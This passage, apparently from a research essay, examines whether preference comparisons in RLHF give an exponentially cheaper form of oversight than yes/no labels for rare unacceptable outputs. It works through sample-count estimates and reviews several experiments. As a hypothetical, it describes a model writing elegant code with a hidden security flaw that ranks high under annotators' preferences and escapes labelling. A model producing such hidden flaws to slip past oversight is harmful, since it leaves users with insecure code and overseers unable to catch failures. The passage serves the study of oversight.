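Preference comparisons are most plausibly an unusually efficient form of oversight when failures are rare. Suppose one output in 10,000 is unacceptable. As in the earlier Gaussian example, once comparisons reveal the direction of the score, the learner can ask for labels only near the bottom of the ranking instead of labeling outputs at random. With 4,096 features and a target error of 1 in 100,000, the formulas give about 68,000 questions for the two-step learner and about 410 million for the passive one. Even if the omitted factors raised the first figure a hundredfold, it would still be only about one-sixtieth of the second.

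A developer could design the system to satisfy several of the missing premises. The learner could ask for labels as well as comparisons, choose its questions in batches, and let annotators compare outputs from different prompts. It could also use fixed features and a linear score, and repeat or cross-check answers to reduce the effect of random errors.

No such design can make ordinary preferences depend on the same score as rare failures. Suppose a model occasionally writes elegant code with a hidden security flaw. If annotators prefer elegant code, the flawed program ranks near the top, and the learner never asks for its label. Labels are no better if the annotator would miss the flaw either way, but an annotator who would find it when asked whether the code is safe might miss it when asked which program is better. The potential saving is largest for rare failures, where ordinary comparisons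 are also least likely to reveal the score that matters.

The experiments give little support for an exponential saving in RLHF. The gains over random comparisons range from nothing to roughly a twelvefold reduction in data, and the largest reduction for language models seems to come from contrast between responses rather than inference. In the main experiments of Zhou and Biyik, Giordani and colleagues, Melikidze and colleagues, and Oh and colleagues, the answers come from simulations or automated judges, and the random baseline also consists of comparisons. Their results therefore show when choosing comparisons carefully helps, but not whether comparisons need fewer answers than yes/no labels about the same outputs.
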